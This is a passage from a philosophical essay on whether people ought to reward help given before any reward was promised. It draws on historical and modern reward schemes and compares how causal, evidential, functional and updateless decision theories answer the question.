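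A similar cutoff applies to tax informants. A 2006 law entitles them to 15% to 30% of what the government collects, but only for information provided on or after 20 December of that year. Earlier informants had to rely on an older scheme that left payment to the tax authority's discretion. In 2014, the US Tax Court agreed to hear a claim from an informant who said he had provided information both before and after the date, so an early tip does not disqualify someone who continues to help.

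A government that followed CDT and cared only about getting more tips would draw the line in much the same place. Paying Stryker might have had some value as a precedent, because people who know about frauds that no programme yet covers could then hope for a reward under a future law. But that hope would be faint, since it would depend on Congress one day creating the right programme and applying it to old tips. The announced reward brings in nearly all the same tips for less money.

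Stryker had come forward without the promise of an award, as Ana does when she helps Ben. The agency later had the information and the money, and knew who had helped, but still did not pay. This somewhat supports Kwa's pessimism, although an agency bound by a statute has less freedom to be generous than a private person or a future civilisation.

### Retroactive funding for public goods

Some software developers have tried to make payment after the fact a regular system. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the team behind Optimism, a network that runs on top of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed it as a way to fund public goods, such as software that anyone can use for free. Their main argument was that people agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. A panel would therefore pay for projects that had already succeeded. Investors who expected those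 payments could fund promising work at the start in return for a share of the reward.

The investors matter because many people cannot afford to work for years in the hope of being paid. If an investor is willing to bet on the later payment, that payment can motivate even a developer who does not know or care whether it will arrive.

Optimism's first round, in late 2021, paid about $1 million to 58 projects. The second, in 2023, paid 10 million OP, the network's own currency, to 195 projects. The third, in January 2024, paid 30 million OP, then worth roughly $100 million, to 501 projects. In 2025, Optimism moved to continuing programmes that scored projects on measures it had published beforehand.

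Only part of this money was a retroactive reward in the strict sense. The first round is the best example, because developers who had done their work before the 2021 proposal had no promise to rely on. By the third round, anybody building software for the network knew that Optimism paid for useful work, though not how much or to whom. The rewards were then closer to an announced prize with vague conditions, and the 2025 programmes were closer still.

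We can tell from the sums that an organisation can be willing to pay for finished work on a large scale, but not how much work the payments caused. Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones would be misleading, because the panel selected projects that were already doing well and would probably have done more work anyway. It would be better to compare projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly missed it, but this would only measure what people do after they are paid. To measure the incentive that matters here, we would need to know which projects would never have started if their founders had expected no reward.

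Optimism also had strong causal reasons to pay. It wanted to keep developers on its network and attract new ones, and each round advertised the next. A round that everyone knew was the last, with recipients who had all left the field, would be a much better test of whether the rewarder still cared about the incentive once the work was done.

Charitable funders sometimes face a smaller version of this problem, when people ask them to pay for a finished project and say they did the work only because they expected this funder to approve of it. If that is true, the applicant reasoned just as Ana does and based her guess on some knowledge of the funder. But the funder can't easily check the claim, and an applicant who would have done the work anyway has good reason to make it too. Funders also make many grants and have a reputation with future applicants, so even a funder who follows CDT may choose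 to pay.

### Prizes and pensions for past acts

Societies have sometimes paid individuals large sums for work that nobody had promised to reward. Edward Jenner published his account of smallpox vaccination in 1798 instead of keeping the method secret. He later petitioned Parliament, which granted him £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807. Parliament had reason to be grateful, but also to show other physicians that they could publish a valuable discovery and still hope to earn money from it.

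Congress has also rewarded soldiers for past service. In 1818, 35 years after the War of Independence ended, it granted pensions to Continental Army veterans in financial need. In 1924, it voted First World War veterans a bonus, most of which was not payable until 1945. Thousands of them marched on Washington in 1932 to demand the money early, and Congress paid in 1936 over President Franklin Roosevelt's veto. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education and helped them buy homes, became law in June 1944 but covered service from September 1940. For people who had already served when it passed, it was at least partly a retroactive reward.

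So material rewards are less rare than a list of statues would suggest. But these cases give little support to the idea that later generations pay in order to have motivated earlier ones, because in each case the beneficiary was still alive and the rewarder still had ordinary reasons to pay. Veterans can vote and march, and a government that may need soldiers again has reason to look after the ones it had. The pensions of 1818 went only to men in need, so they were poor relief as well as a reward. Many of the people covered by the GI Bill had been conscripts, who had to serve regardless of what they expected to receive. Jenner was able to petition for himself.

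Such cases also don't show how often people who did comparable good received anything, which Ana would need to know. Famous benefactors who got money are easy to find, and so are ones who got none.

Private donors have created rewards for more sudden acts. Andrew Carnegie set up the Carnegie Hero Fund in 1904 with $5 million, after two men died trying to rescue others from a mine explosion in Pennsylvania. The fund gives medals and money to civilians who risk their lives to save someone. Carnegie did not expect it to produce more heroes, because he thought heroic action was impulsive. He created it so that injured rescuers, and the families of those who died, would not suffer financially as well.

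The Future of Life Award is a purer case of payment for past acts, because several of its recipients had died before anyone offered them the money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, first gave the award in 2017 to Vasili Arkhipov. He was an officer on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and he refused his consent when the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov had died in 1998, so his family accepted the $50,000. The next award went to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov had died in 2017, and his family also received $50,000. He had received some money in his lifetime, including a German peace prize of €25,000 in 2013.

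The award could not have influenced either man. The institute did not exist until 2014, more than half a century after Arkhipov's decision, and nobody on the submarine could have estimated what it would do. Both men also had no time to think about distant benefactors, and the chance of preventing a nuclear war is a far stronger reason to act than any prize. In terms of the Ana and Ben example, tracking was practically zero, and both men would have acted as they did without the award.

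The institute may still have had good causal reasons to give the award. The award publicises how close the world has come to nuclear war, and an officer in a future crisis might remember that people came to admire Arkhipov for refusing. Other recipients, such as the biologist Matthew Meselson in 2019, were alive and could use the recognition to continue their work. But suppose the institute had paid Arkhipov's family in secret, and the payment had none of these effects. Some people would still think it right, because Arkhipov did something of enormous value and got little for it. That judgement rests on gratitude or desert, and it would be just as strong if Arkhipov had never considered that he might be rewarded.

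## Evidential decision theory: payment as evidence

Under CDT, Ben keeps his money because paying Ana cannot affect help she has already given. EDT treats acts as evidence even about things they do not affect, so it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Whether it also recommends paying Ana depends on what Ben knows when he chooses.

The evidential value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

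The sum runs over the possible states s of the world. P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent does a, and u(a, s) is how good the outcome would be. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) compares this with a version of CDT that uses the same sum but replaces P(s | a) with the unconditional probability P(s). The two theories can therefore disagree only when an act is evidence about something it does not cause.

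### When Ben knows that Ana helped

The state that matters to Ben is whether Ana helped. He has seen that she did, so its probability is 1 whether he pays or refuses:

V(pay) = 1 × 900 = 900

V(refuse) = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

Under EDT, he should keep the money. Paying may be a sign that he is the kind of person Ana would help, but he already has much better evidence that she helped. Someone can therefore reject CDT, take one box in Newcomb's problem, and still see no reason to pay for a past favour. If Habryka is right that theories which rule out retroactive incentives are false, both CDT and ordinary EDT are false.

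*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) reached the same result for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The paper defined two forms of EDT for agents that make a series of choices. One treats only the next action as evidence, while the other treats the agent's whole future policy that way. Under either form, the agent would take both boxes after looking, so it prefers not to look.

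Evaluating his policy instead of a single act would not lead Ben to pay. He already knows that Ana helped, and no policy he chooses would be evidence that she didn't. To get a different answer, he would have to set that knowledge aside, as an updateless version of EDT does.

### When Ben has to choose first

Now suppose that Ben must instruct a trustee before he learns whether Ana helped. The trustee can either pay her 100 if she did or pay her nothing. Ben thinks the probability that she helped is 0.4 if he is a payer and 0.3 if he is not. Then

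V(pay if helped) = 0.4 × 900 = 360

V(never pay) = 0.3 × 1,000 = 300

and EDT tells him to pay. The gap between the two probabilities does not have to be large. If the chance of help is 0.4 for a payer, paying is better as long as the chance for a non-payer is below 0.36.

In the earlier example, Ana decided on Monday and acted on Wednesday, so by Tuesday a causal reasoner had no reason to arrange to pay her. An evidential reasoner would still make the arrangement if he had not heard what she decided. Once he saw her help on Wednesday, he would want to cancel it.

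He might want to cancel even before he is certain that she helped. Suppose he hears a rumour that she did, and such a rumour is six times as likely if she helped as if she did not, whether or not he is a payer. The probability that she helped then rises to 0.8 if he is a payer and 0.72 if he is not, which makes paying and refusing equally good. If the rumour is any more reliable, refusing is better.

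| What Ben knows when he chooses | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about what Ana did | 360 | 300 |
| A fairly reliable rumour that she helped | 720 | 720 |
| That she helped | 900 | 1,000 |

This is a serious limitation, because people usually find out that someone has helped them before they consider a reward. It also gives Ben an odd reason to avoid learning what Ana did. If he expects to learn this before he instructs the trustee, he can foresee that he will refuse, and being someone who refuses is worth 300 to him. He would give up as much as 60 to stay ignorant until he has sent his instructions.

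*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a similar problem using a game with 20 players who know that they think alike. Each can either give $2 to every other player or take $5 for herself. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. An evidential reasoner gives if her own giving is good enough evidence that the others will too. But suppose a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the replies tells her that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. Her choice is now almost no further evidence about theirs, so she takes the $5. If the postal worker gives every player a prediction like this, nearly all of them take the money, and they end up much poorer than if he had said nothing.

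Oesterheld suggests that people who reason this way should commit in advance to doing what they would have wanted to do before hearing such news. If Ben follows EDT and made that commitment early enough, he would pay Ana even after seeing her help. If he never made it, he should still keep the money under ordinary EDT.

### Whether Ben's motives already tell him enough

One possible explanation for the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 is that Ana met Ben and could tell roughly how grateful a person he is. His gratitude would then make her more likely to help and him more likely to pay, without either choice affecting the other.

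This resembles a well-known objection to EDT, in which smoking is harmless but one gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to advise against it, and nearly everyone thinks this is bad advice. According to the tickle defence, the gene leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, and a person can tell whether she has the urge. Once she knows, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes, so EDT lets her smoke. The name comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser feels a tickle in her finger whenever the million is in the box.

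The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person always has something that does the work of a tickle, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument formally. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and assume that whatever links the act A to the state S can influence the act only through them. For an agent who knows T,

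P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

so the act is no longer evidence about the state.

Suppose Ben notices that he is grateful, and thinks that grateful people get help 40% of the time whatever they later decide to do. Paying is now worth 0.4 × 900 = 360, and refusing is worth 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. If he finds that he is ungrateful and the chance is 30%, paying is worth 270 and refusing 300. He should refuse in either case, so if the tickle defence succeeds, not knowing whether Ana helped no longer gives him a reason to pay.

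One reply is that people often do not know their own motives. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book defending EDT, points out that decision theory only requires people to choose what is best given their actual beliefs and desires, which they can do without being able to describe them. Ben may learn how grateful he is only when he finds himself paying, in which case the payment still gives him new evidence. The commentary also doubts that deliberation can reveal people's motives in time. While a smoker is undecided, smoking would still be bad news, and by the time she is certain what she will do, she has already decided.

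An agent who learns about herself by deliberating may also never reach a decision. Brian Skyrms modelled a chooser in Newcomb's problem who leans further towards whichever option currently looks better, while the link between her choice and the money fades as she becomes sure of either option. If she starts out leaning towards one box, she grows more confident that she will take it. This weakens the link, and taking both boxes begins to look attractive. She can end up almost sure that she will take one box without ever fully deciding to.

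Huttegger changed one assumption, so that in his model the link fades as she deliberates, however sure she is of her choice, and she always ends by taking both boxes. This repairs the defence for Newcomb's problem, but Khan found that it does not work in every case. In Death in Damascus, a woman must choose which city to be in while Death, who predicts people well, waits in the city where he expects her. Each city looks worse as soon as she leans towards it, and the model makes EDT and CDT agree in this case only with further, questionable assumptions.

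Ben's case depends more on how Ana made her guess. If she judged him by his manner, he can probably notice most of what she noticed, and the tickle defence is strong. If she worked through his reasoning and predicted where it would lead, knowing his motives may not be enough for the defence to succeed, because he has not yet reached the conclusion she predicted. Oesterheld similarly separates correlations that come from a shared cause, such as a gene, from those that exist because two agents reason alike, and argues that one can ignore the first kind without ignoring the second. Most people guess how a stranger will behave from his manner and his past, and rarely by reconstructing his reasoning, so the case for paying is weak under EDT even when Ben doesn't know which method Ana used.

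### Rewarders elsewhere in the universe

Even if Ben knows that Ana helped and understands his own motives perfectly, he does not know what other people in his position do. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that this ignorance can give him a reason to cooperate. The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who think much as people on Earth do but are too far away for any contact. If so, Ben's choice is evidence about theirs, and if he pays, he should be a little more confident that similar rewarders elsewhere pay too.

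Oesterheld developed the idea as a form of trade between people with different values. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world where little suffering is left. She can achieve either 1 more unit of what she wants or 100 units of what agents elsewhere want, such as art and science. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world full of art and suffering, and can either add a little more art or greatly reduce suffering. If the two think alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence of the other's, and both do better by their own values when both are generous.

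The selfish Ben of the original example gains nothing from this, because no distant payment will reach him. For it to matter to him, he has to care about what happens elsewhere. Even then, each payment only moves 100 from a rewarder to an actor, so a billion such payments are worth nothing to him unless he favours actors over rewarders. He could, however, value the help that distant actors give in expectation of rewards.

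Suppose a billion rewarders make choices linked to Ben's, and his paying makes each of them 1% more likely to pay. These figures, which Oesterheld uses as an illustration, imply 10 million more payers. If each additional payer has a 0.4 chance of having been helped instead of 0.3, there are a million more acts of help. Each is worth 1,000 to the rewarder and costs the actor 40, so the total gain is 960 million. If Ben cares about distant strangers even one millionth as much as he cares about himself, that gain is worth 960 to him, so he should pay his 100.

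Nobody knows the real figures, and such a large total can make it easy to overlook that one of the factors may be zero. If the distant rewarders use the help for purposes that Ben opposes, the total is negative, and his own payment is bad news.

The link between Ben's payment and other rewarders' payments must also hold once he takes into account why he is paying. Oesterheld stresses that acting for a particular reason gives no evidence about people who do not recognise that reason. If Ben pays because he accepts ECL, he learns only about other rewarders who accept it, and they may be rare. If he pays out of gratitude, he learns about grateful rewarders, but he may have known already that he was grateful, in which case paying gives him little new evidence. And for the payments to bring about more help, the actors near those rewarders must have been able to tell that the rewarders would pay.

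In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) works out when a compromise benefits agents with a given set of values. With two sets of values and a very large number of agents, Ben's values gain if

(chance that another agent has the other values) × (what Ben's values gain when it compromises)

is greater than

(chance that another agent shares Ben's values) × (what Ben's values lose when it compromises).

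If Ben is certain that every agent linked to him has exactly his values, the first quantity is zero and no trade is possible. To trade, he needs agents who reason as he does but want different things. The players in Oesterheld's game meet this condition even though they are equally selfish, because each wants money in her own account.

Ben's choice may be evidence even about agents very unlike him. Oesterheld argues that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory, though he concedes that there is no agreed way to calculate how strongly their choices are linked. Agents also gain less from trade when they are unsure about each other. In one of Treutlein's models, each side's returns from spending resources on its own values grow with the square root of the amount spent. The gains from trade then fall roughly with the square of the probability that each side assigns to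 agents of the other kind, so halving that probability cuts the gains to about a quarter. The gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

Ben also has no clear way to estimate the link. He would like to work out what others do if he pays and then choose, but they are trying to make the same inference about agents like him. Treutlein notes that the beliefs therefore can't be cleanly separated from the choice, and reports that Max Daniel, who read a draft, connected this problem with his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, still maintains a list of work on ECL, but CLR's *Overview* says that ECL is not currently a research priority.

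Even if ECL works, it does not particularly favour retroactive rewards. It gives Ben a reason to do whatever benefits other agents' values most for each unit he gives up. He could pay Ana, but he might do more by spending the 100 on someone who is still deciding whether to help. ECL would favour paying Ana only if distant actors respond to rewards strongly enough to make that the better use of his money.

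### What Ana's choice tells her

Ana's choice can be evidence too. Helping is worth 100p − 40 to her, where p is the probability that Ben pays. Under CDT, p is her estimate of whether he would pay if she helped, and she does not revise it because of what she is about to do. Under EDT, p is the probability that he pays given that she helps. Suppose she would normally estimate 0.38, but she sees helping as evidence that people who reason as she does take one-time favours seriously, and so raises her estimate to 0.42. She then expects to lose 2 by helping under CDT and to gain 2 under EDT.

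For this to work, Ana's willingness to risk 40 on a stranger must be evidence that Ben is willing to pay a stranger 100. But they face different choices, and Ben will already have what he wanted when he makes his. The tickle defence also applies, because Ana may know how seriously she takes such favours before she acts.

Ana's choice is probably better evidence about other people in her position. In Oesterheld's game, giving costs a player $5 and each additional giver brings her $2, so she should give if doing so raises the expected number of other givers by more than 2.5 out of 19. Similarly, Ana might value every act of help by someone like her at 2. She would then have reason to help, even without payment from Ben, if she took her choice as a sign of more than 20 additional such acts. The evidence would be strongest for exact copies of her, such as simulations that a later civilisation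 might run. It is usually weak for ordinary people on Earth because, as Oesterheld accepts, they have plenty of other information about how people behave.

Ana would have this reason to help even if she were sure that Ben would never pay. The more she relies on it, the less her choice depends on his policy, and the less he gains by being someone who pays.

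## Functional and updateless theories: payment as a policy

Under CDT and ordinary EDT, Ben keeps his money once he has seen Ana help. FDT and UDT recommend paying, and their proponents usually argue for this with the story of a man stranded in a desert.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit told the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, his car breaks down at night in a desert, and only one other driver is nearby. He offers her a large reward, payable when they arrive, if she takes him home. But he always does what is best for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. He knows he would have no reason to pay once he was home, so he cannot make a promise she will believe, and she leaves him there.

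*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that set out FDT, gives a version of this with numbers. A driver will take a dying traveller to the city only if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

Neither a causal nor an evidential reasoner would pay once he is in the city, for the same reasons as Ben. If he can foresee this in the desert, he cannot honestly say that he will pay, and the driver will probably leave him to die. If she is equally accurate with honest and dishonest travellers, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one who would not.

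Ana is in the driver's position because she must predict whether Ben will pay before she decides whether to help. Ben is in the position of the traveller at the cash machine. He has already received help worth 1,000, and the 100 he could keep corresponds to the fare.

The traveller has given his word, however, so his payment is not strictly a retroactive reward. Under FDT, the promise matters only because it gives the driver something to test. If she could read his intentions without asking, the calculation would be the same. But the promise may strongly affect people's intuitions. Yudkowsky and Soares regard paying the driver as equivalent to leaving the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but note that some philosophers would pay the driver and still take the $1,000. They suspect that the way each story is told explains the difference, including the moral overtones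 of betraying someone who saved your life. If so, the popularity of paying the driver is only weak evidence that Ben should pay, because many people may just think that the traveller should keep his promise.

### What FDT and UDT calculate

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add the same numbers, they display the same answer. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same mathematical function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes the results as identical for logical reasons, not causal ones. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and we would learn nothing about one by repainting the other. Under FDT, an accurate model of Ben's reasoning is like the second calculator, while a gene that happens to be common among people who pay is like the colour.

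The FDT formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's beliefs, and G is a map of what depends on what, including logical dependence. The agent's observations are x, V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value. The "do" operation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one item on the map to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged.

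CDT's formula is similar, but it sets the agent's physical act and treats x as a known fact about the world, whereas FDT's formula sets the output of the agent's decision procedure and uses x only to determine which output to set.

Suppose Ana predicts Ben perfectly. Ben has seen her help, so he considers what his procedure outputs when it receives the information that she helped.

Ben first sets this output to "pay". Ana's prediction depends on it, so on his map she expects to receive 100. Helping would then leave her 60 better off, so she helps. Ben receives 1,000, pays her 100 and ends with 900.

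Then he sets the output to "refuse". Ana expects no payment and would lose 40 by helping, so she stays home and Ben ends with 0. Since 900 is more than 0, his procedure outputs "pay", and he pays.

People find the second step strange because Ben imagines a world in which Ana never helped, even though he knows she did. He thinks that if his procedure refused in this situation, a perfect predictor would have known, so he cannot have both the help and the extra 100. He doesn't believe that paying sends a signal into the past. A causal reasoner compares 900 with 1,000, but getting the 1,000 would require a perfect predictor to have made a mistake.

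Yudkowsky and Soares do the same calculation for the transparent boxes and find that an FDT agent again leaves the extra $1,000, even if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

UDT compares whole policies. If Ben can pay 100 or nothing when Ana helps, and 100 or nothing when she doesn't, he has four policies to choose from.

| Ben's policy | Ana's total if she helps | Ana's total if she does not | What Ana does | Ben's total |
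|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only if helped | +60 | 0 | Helps | +900 |
| Never pay | −40 | 0 | Stays at home | 0 |
| Always pay | +60 | +100 | Stays at home | −100 |
| Pay only if not helped | −40 | +100 | Stays at home | −100 |

The first policy is the best. Always paying would be generous, but it would give Ana no reason to help. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their formula for choosing single acts but prefer a version for choosing whole policies. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

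The last policy would make Ana wrong either way if she simply predicted whether Ben will pay her. If she predicted that he would, she would help and he would refuse. If she predicted that he would not, she would stay at home and he would pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this kind of contradiction by making predictions depend on the agent's decision rule. Ana should therefore ask what Ben would do if she helped, which has an answer even if she never helps.

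### Six theories and Ben's choice

MacDermott and colleagues show that FDT differs from CDT in two ways. One is that FDT takes account of logical dependence, but the other matters more for Ben's choice to pay under FDT.

The theories differ partly in what "if I pay" means. In evidential decision theory, it means that Ben learns that he pays. In causal decision theory, it means that something physically makes him pay. In functional decision theory, it means that every instance of his decision procedure outputs the decision to pay.

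The other difference is whether he updates on his observations, that is, treats what he has seen as given when he compares his options. Combining the three meanings of "if" with updating or not updating gives six theories. Ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful, while FDT is updateless.

| Theory | Transparent boxes, according to MacDermott and colleagues | Value to Ben of paying | Value to Ben of refusing | Derived verdict for Ben |
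|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both | 900 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| CDT | Take both | 900 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | Take both | 900 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | 900 | 0 | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | 900 | 0 | Pay |
| FDT | Take one | 900 | 0 | Pay |

Only the verdicts on the boxes come from the paper. The values and verdicts for Ben follow from putting his payoffs into the paper's six formulas, assuming that Ana met him and predicted him perfectly.

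All three updateless theories favour paying, while the three updateful ones favour refusing. Evaluating policies instead of acts isn't enough to favour paying if Ben still treats Ana's help as certain, as he does under ordinary EDT. So someone could agree with causal theorists that only causes matter and still think Ben should pay, if they judged his policy as it looked before Ana decided.

That argument requires his policy to be one of the causes of Ana's estimate. Suppose she never meets him, but studies an exact copy of him running on a computer elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues consider the prisoner's dilemma, which the two copies of a program played in an earlier example. Under updateless CDT, each copy defects, because physically changing one copy's policy would not change the other's.

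The same reasoning implies that, under updateless CDT, Ben should refuse if Ana studied only his copy. He should still pay under FDT, because he and the copy compute the same function, and under updateless EDT, because his policy is evidence of the copy's policy.

A rewarder who comes into existence after the act is at best in a similar position. Its policy cannot have caused anyone's estimate, so updateless CDT gives it no reason to pay. The other two theories can give it a reason if the actor could predict the rewarder at all.

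MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking gene.

### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

Philosophers defended similar conclusions long before FDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory closely resembles Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and a proposal by David Gauthier.

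In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by cheating them. People can partly see each other's dispositions, so constrained maximisers get opportunities that straightforward maximisers do not. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that it is then rational to act as one.

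Parfit rejected the second step. He thought it could be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. On his view, Ben might be wise to turn himself into someone who pays, but he would still be acting irrationally when he paid.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier later proposed a narrower test, under which an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves him better off than he would have been without the plan. Paying passes this test, because Ben ends with 900 if he pays and would have had nothing if he had not been disposed to pay.

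In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen distinguished sophisticated from resolute choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and adopts only plans that he will still want to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it. A sophisticated Ben therefore needs a trustee to make him pay, while a resolute Ben can decide on Sunday to pay and do so when the time comes. McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their own standards, partly because they don't have to spend anything on binding themselves.

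But resolute choice requires an earlier plan. If Ben never thought about Ana until after she had helped, he has no resolution to keep. Under UDT, he works out which policy he would have chosen and follows it anyway. UDT therefore extends to retroactive rewards, since a rewarder who promised nothing has often planned nothing. UDT is also harder to defend, because a proponent has to explain why Ben should keep a resolution he never made.

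### Whether a certain loss can be rational

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in part that a causal or evidential reasoner who knew about the transparent boxes in advance would bind herself to take only one. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one were bound.

Following FDT also saves Ben money. He would not pay to bind himself in advance or to avoid learning what Ana had done, because neither would change his choice.

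Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers tend to get more of what they want. They argue that proponents of every theory should be glad to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents would hope their children never learned the correct theory of rationality.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who knows exactly what situation she is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Ben knows that Ana has helped and that he will have 1,000 if he refuses and 900 if he pays, so it implies that he should refuse.

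MacAskill illustrates the objection with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb, which will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb there only because it forecast that she would take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb.

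Under FDT, she should take the box with the bomb. A policy of taking it kills her only if the predictor is wrong, which happens once in 10²⁴ cases, while a policy of taking the right-hand box nearly always costs her $100. By this reasoning, the right-hand box is better only if she values her life at more than $10²⁶.

One reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver in the desert, so anyone who thinks the traveller should pay already rejects it. Another is that the two sides disagree about how to maximise utility, and the principle assumes one side's answer. Neither reply will persuade someone who would refuse to pay the driver.

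Bomb is also a much harder case for FDT than Ben's. If the woman takes the box with the bomb, the predictor was wrong about her, and her policy has led to a disaster. Ana was right about Ben if he pays, and he has 900 because he is someone who pays. Gauthier's later test separates the two cases, because the woman would be worse off carrying out her policy than if she had never had it, while Ben is better off. Someone can therefore consistently reject FDT's answer in Bomb and still think that Ben should pay, though this requires a different theory from the usual versions of FDT and UDT.

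Schwarz agrees with MacAskill that FDT gives absurd advice, but he is more modest about proving it, conceding that neither side can establish its answer from neutral premises. He thinks that how someone came to face a choice is generally irrelevant to what she should now do. He responds to the claim that a different sort of person would probably have avoided the situation by asking, "How is that even relevant?"

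He also disputes the appeal to results, because who ends up richer depends on which people one compares. Refusers end up richer among the people Ana has already helped, but payers end up richer among all the people she could help.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. They exclude cases where someone punishes agents for following FDT, but admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz thinks no independent definition makes FDT the winner in every fair problem.

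One of his cases involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He greatly values existing, so under FDT he has children and is miserable, while a causal reasoner with the same father stays childless and is happier.

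A commenter replied that FDT also makes it more likely that such people exist, but Schwarz saw no meaningful sense in which they do better. In this case, the man gives something up for a benefit he already has, although his father never tried to predict him. Many people who would pay the driver would probably find this much harder to accept.

Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent should care which problems it is likely to face. For a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner who cares about other people. This proposal resembles Frank's account of emotions as commitment devices, and it would often lead to the same result as FDT, since Ben will pay if he feels grateful enough. But a grateful Ben might reward Ana even if she would have helped anyone, whereas a selfish follower of FDT would reward her only if her help depended on his policy.

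### What depends on a decision

To use the FDT formula, Ben needs a map showing what would be different if his procedure gave a different output. There is no settled account of how to draw one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues write that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could find out what she needs to know.

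Part of the difficulty is that a fixed procedure with a fixed input has only one possible output. If Ben's procedure outputs "pay", then supposing that it outputs "refuse" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they do so to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so by this reasoning, if Ben refused, Ana would have stayed at home and would also have helped.

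It is also unclear how much else should change when we suppose that Ben's procedure refuses to pay Ana, such as whether it would also refuse to pay a taxi driver. Schwarz warns that unless one can hold the answers to other problems fixed, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven claims, even though each claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. They also argue that CDT has a similar problem, because a causal reasoner in a deterministic world can perform only one act but still imagines performing others.

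Schwarz answers that an agent can imagine acting differently without assuming anything logically impossible. He suggests that she could suppose she is the kind of person who would pay, which is an ordinary supposition because such people could exist.

His suggestion would be enough for the original example, where updateless CDT and updateless EDT also favour paying. The lack of an account of logical dependence is therefore not a decisive objection to Ben's paying Ana. It is a more serious problem when the rewarder could not have influenced the actor, because updateless CDT then gives no reason to pay. That leaves updateless EDT, under which a coincidence can count as a reason to pay, and FDT, which needs the missing account of logical dependence.

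The problem is worse when the predictor is an ordinary person. Ana does not run a copy of Ben's procedure. She may notice how he talks about people who have helped him, remember a cousin who resembled him, and then follow a hunch. Her guess may depend partly on how Ben reasons and partly on incidental features, like the colour of the calculators. FDT does not yet offer a way to tell how much of it depends on his reasoning.

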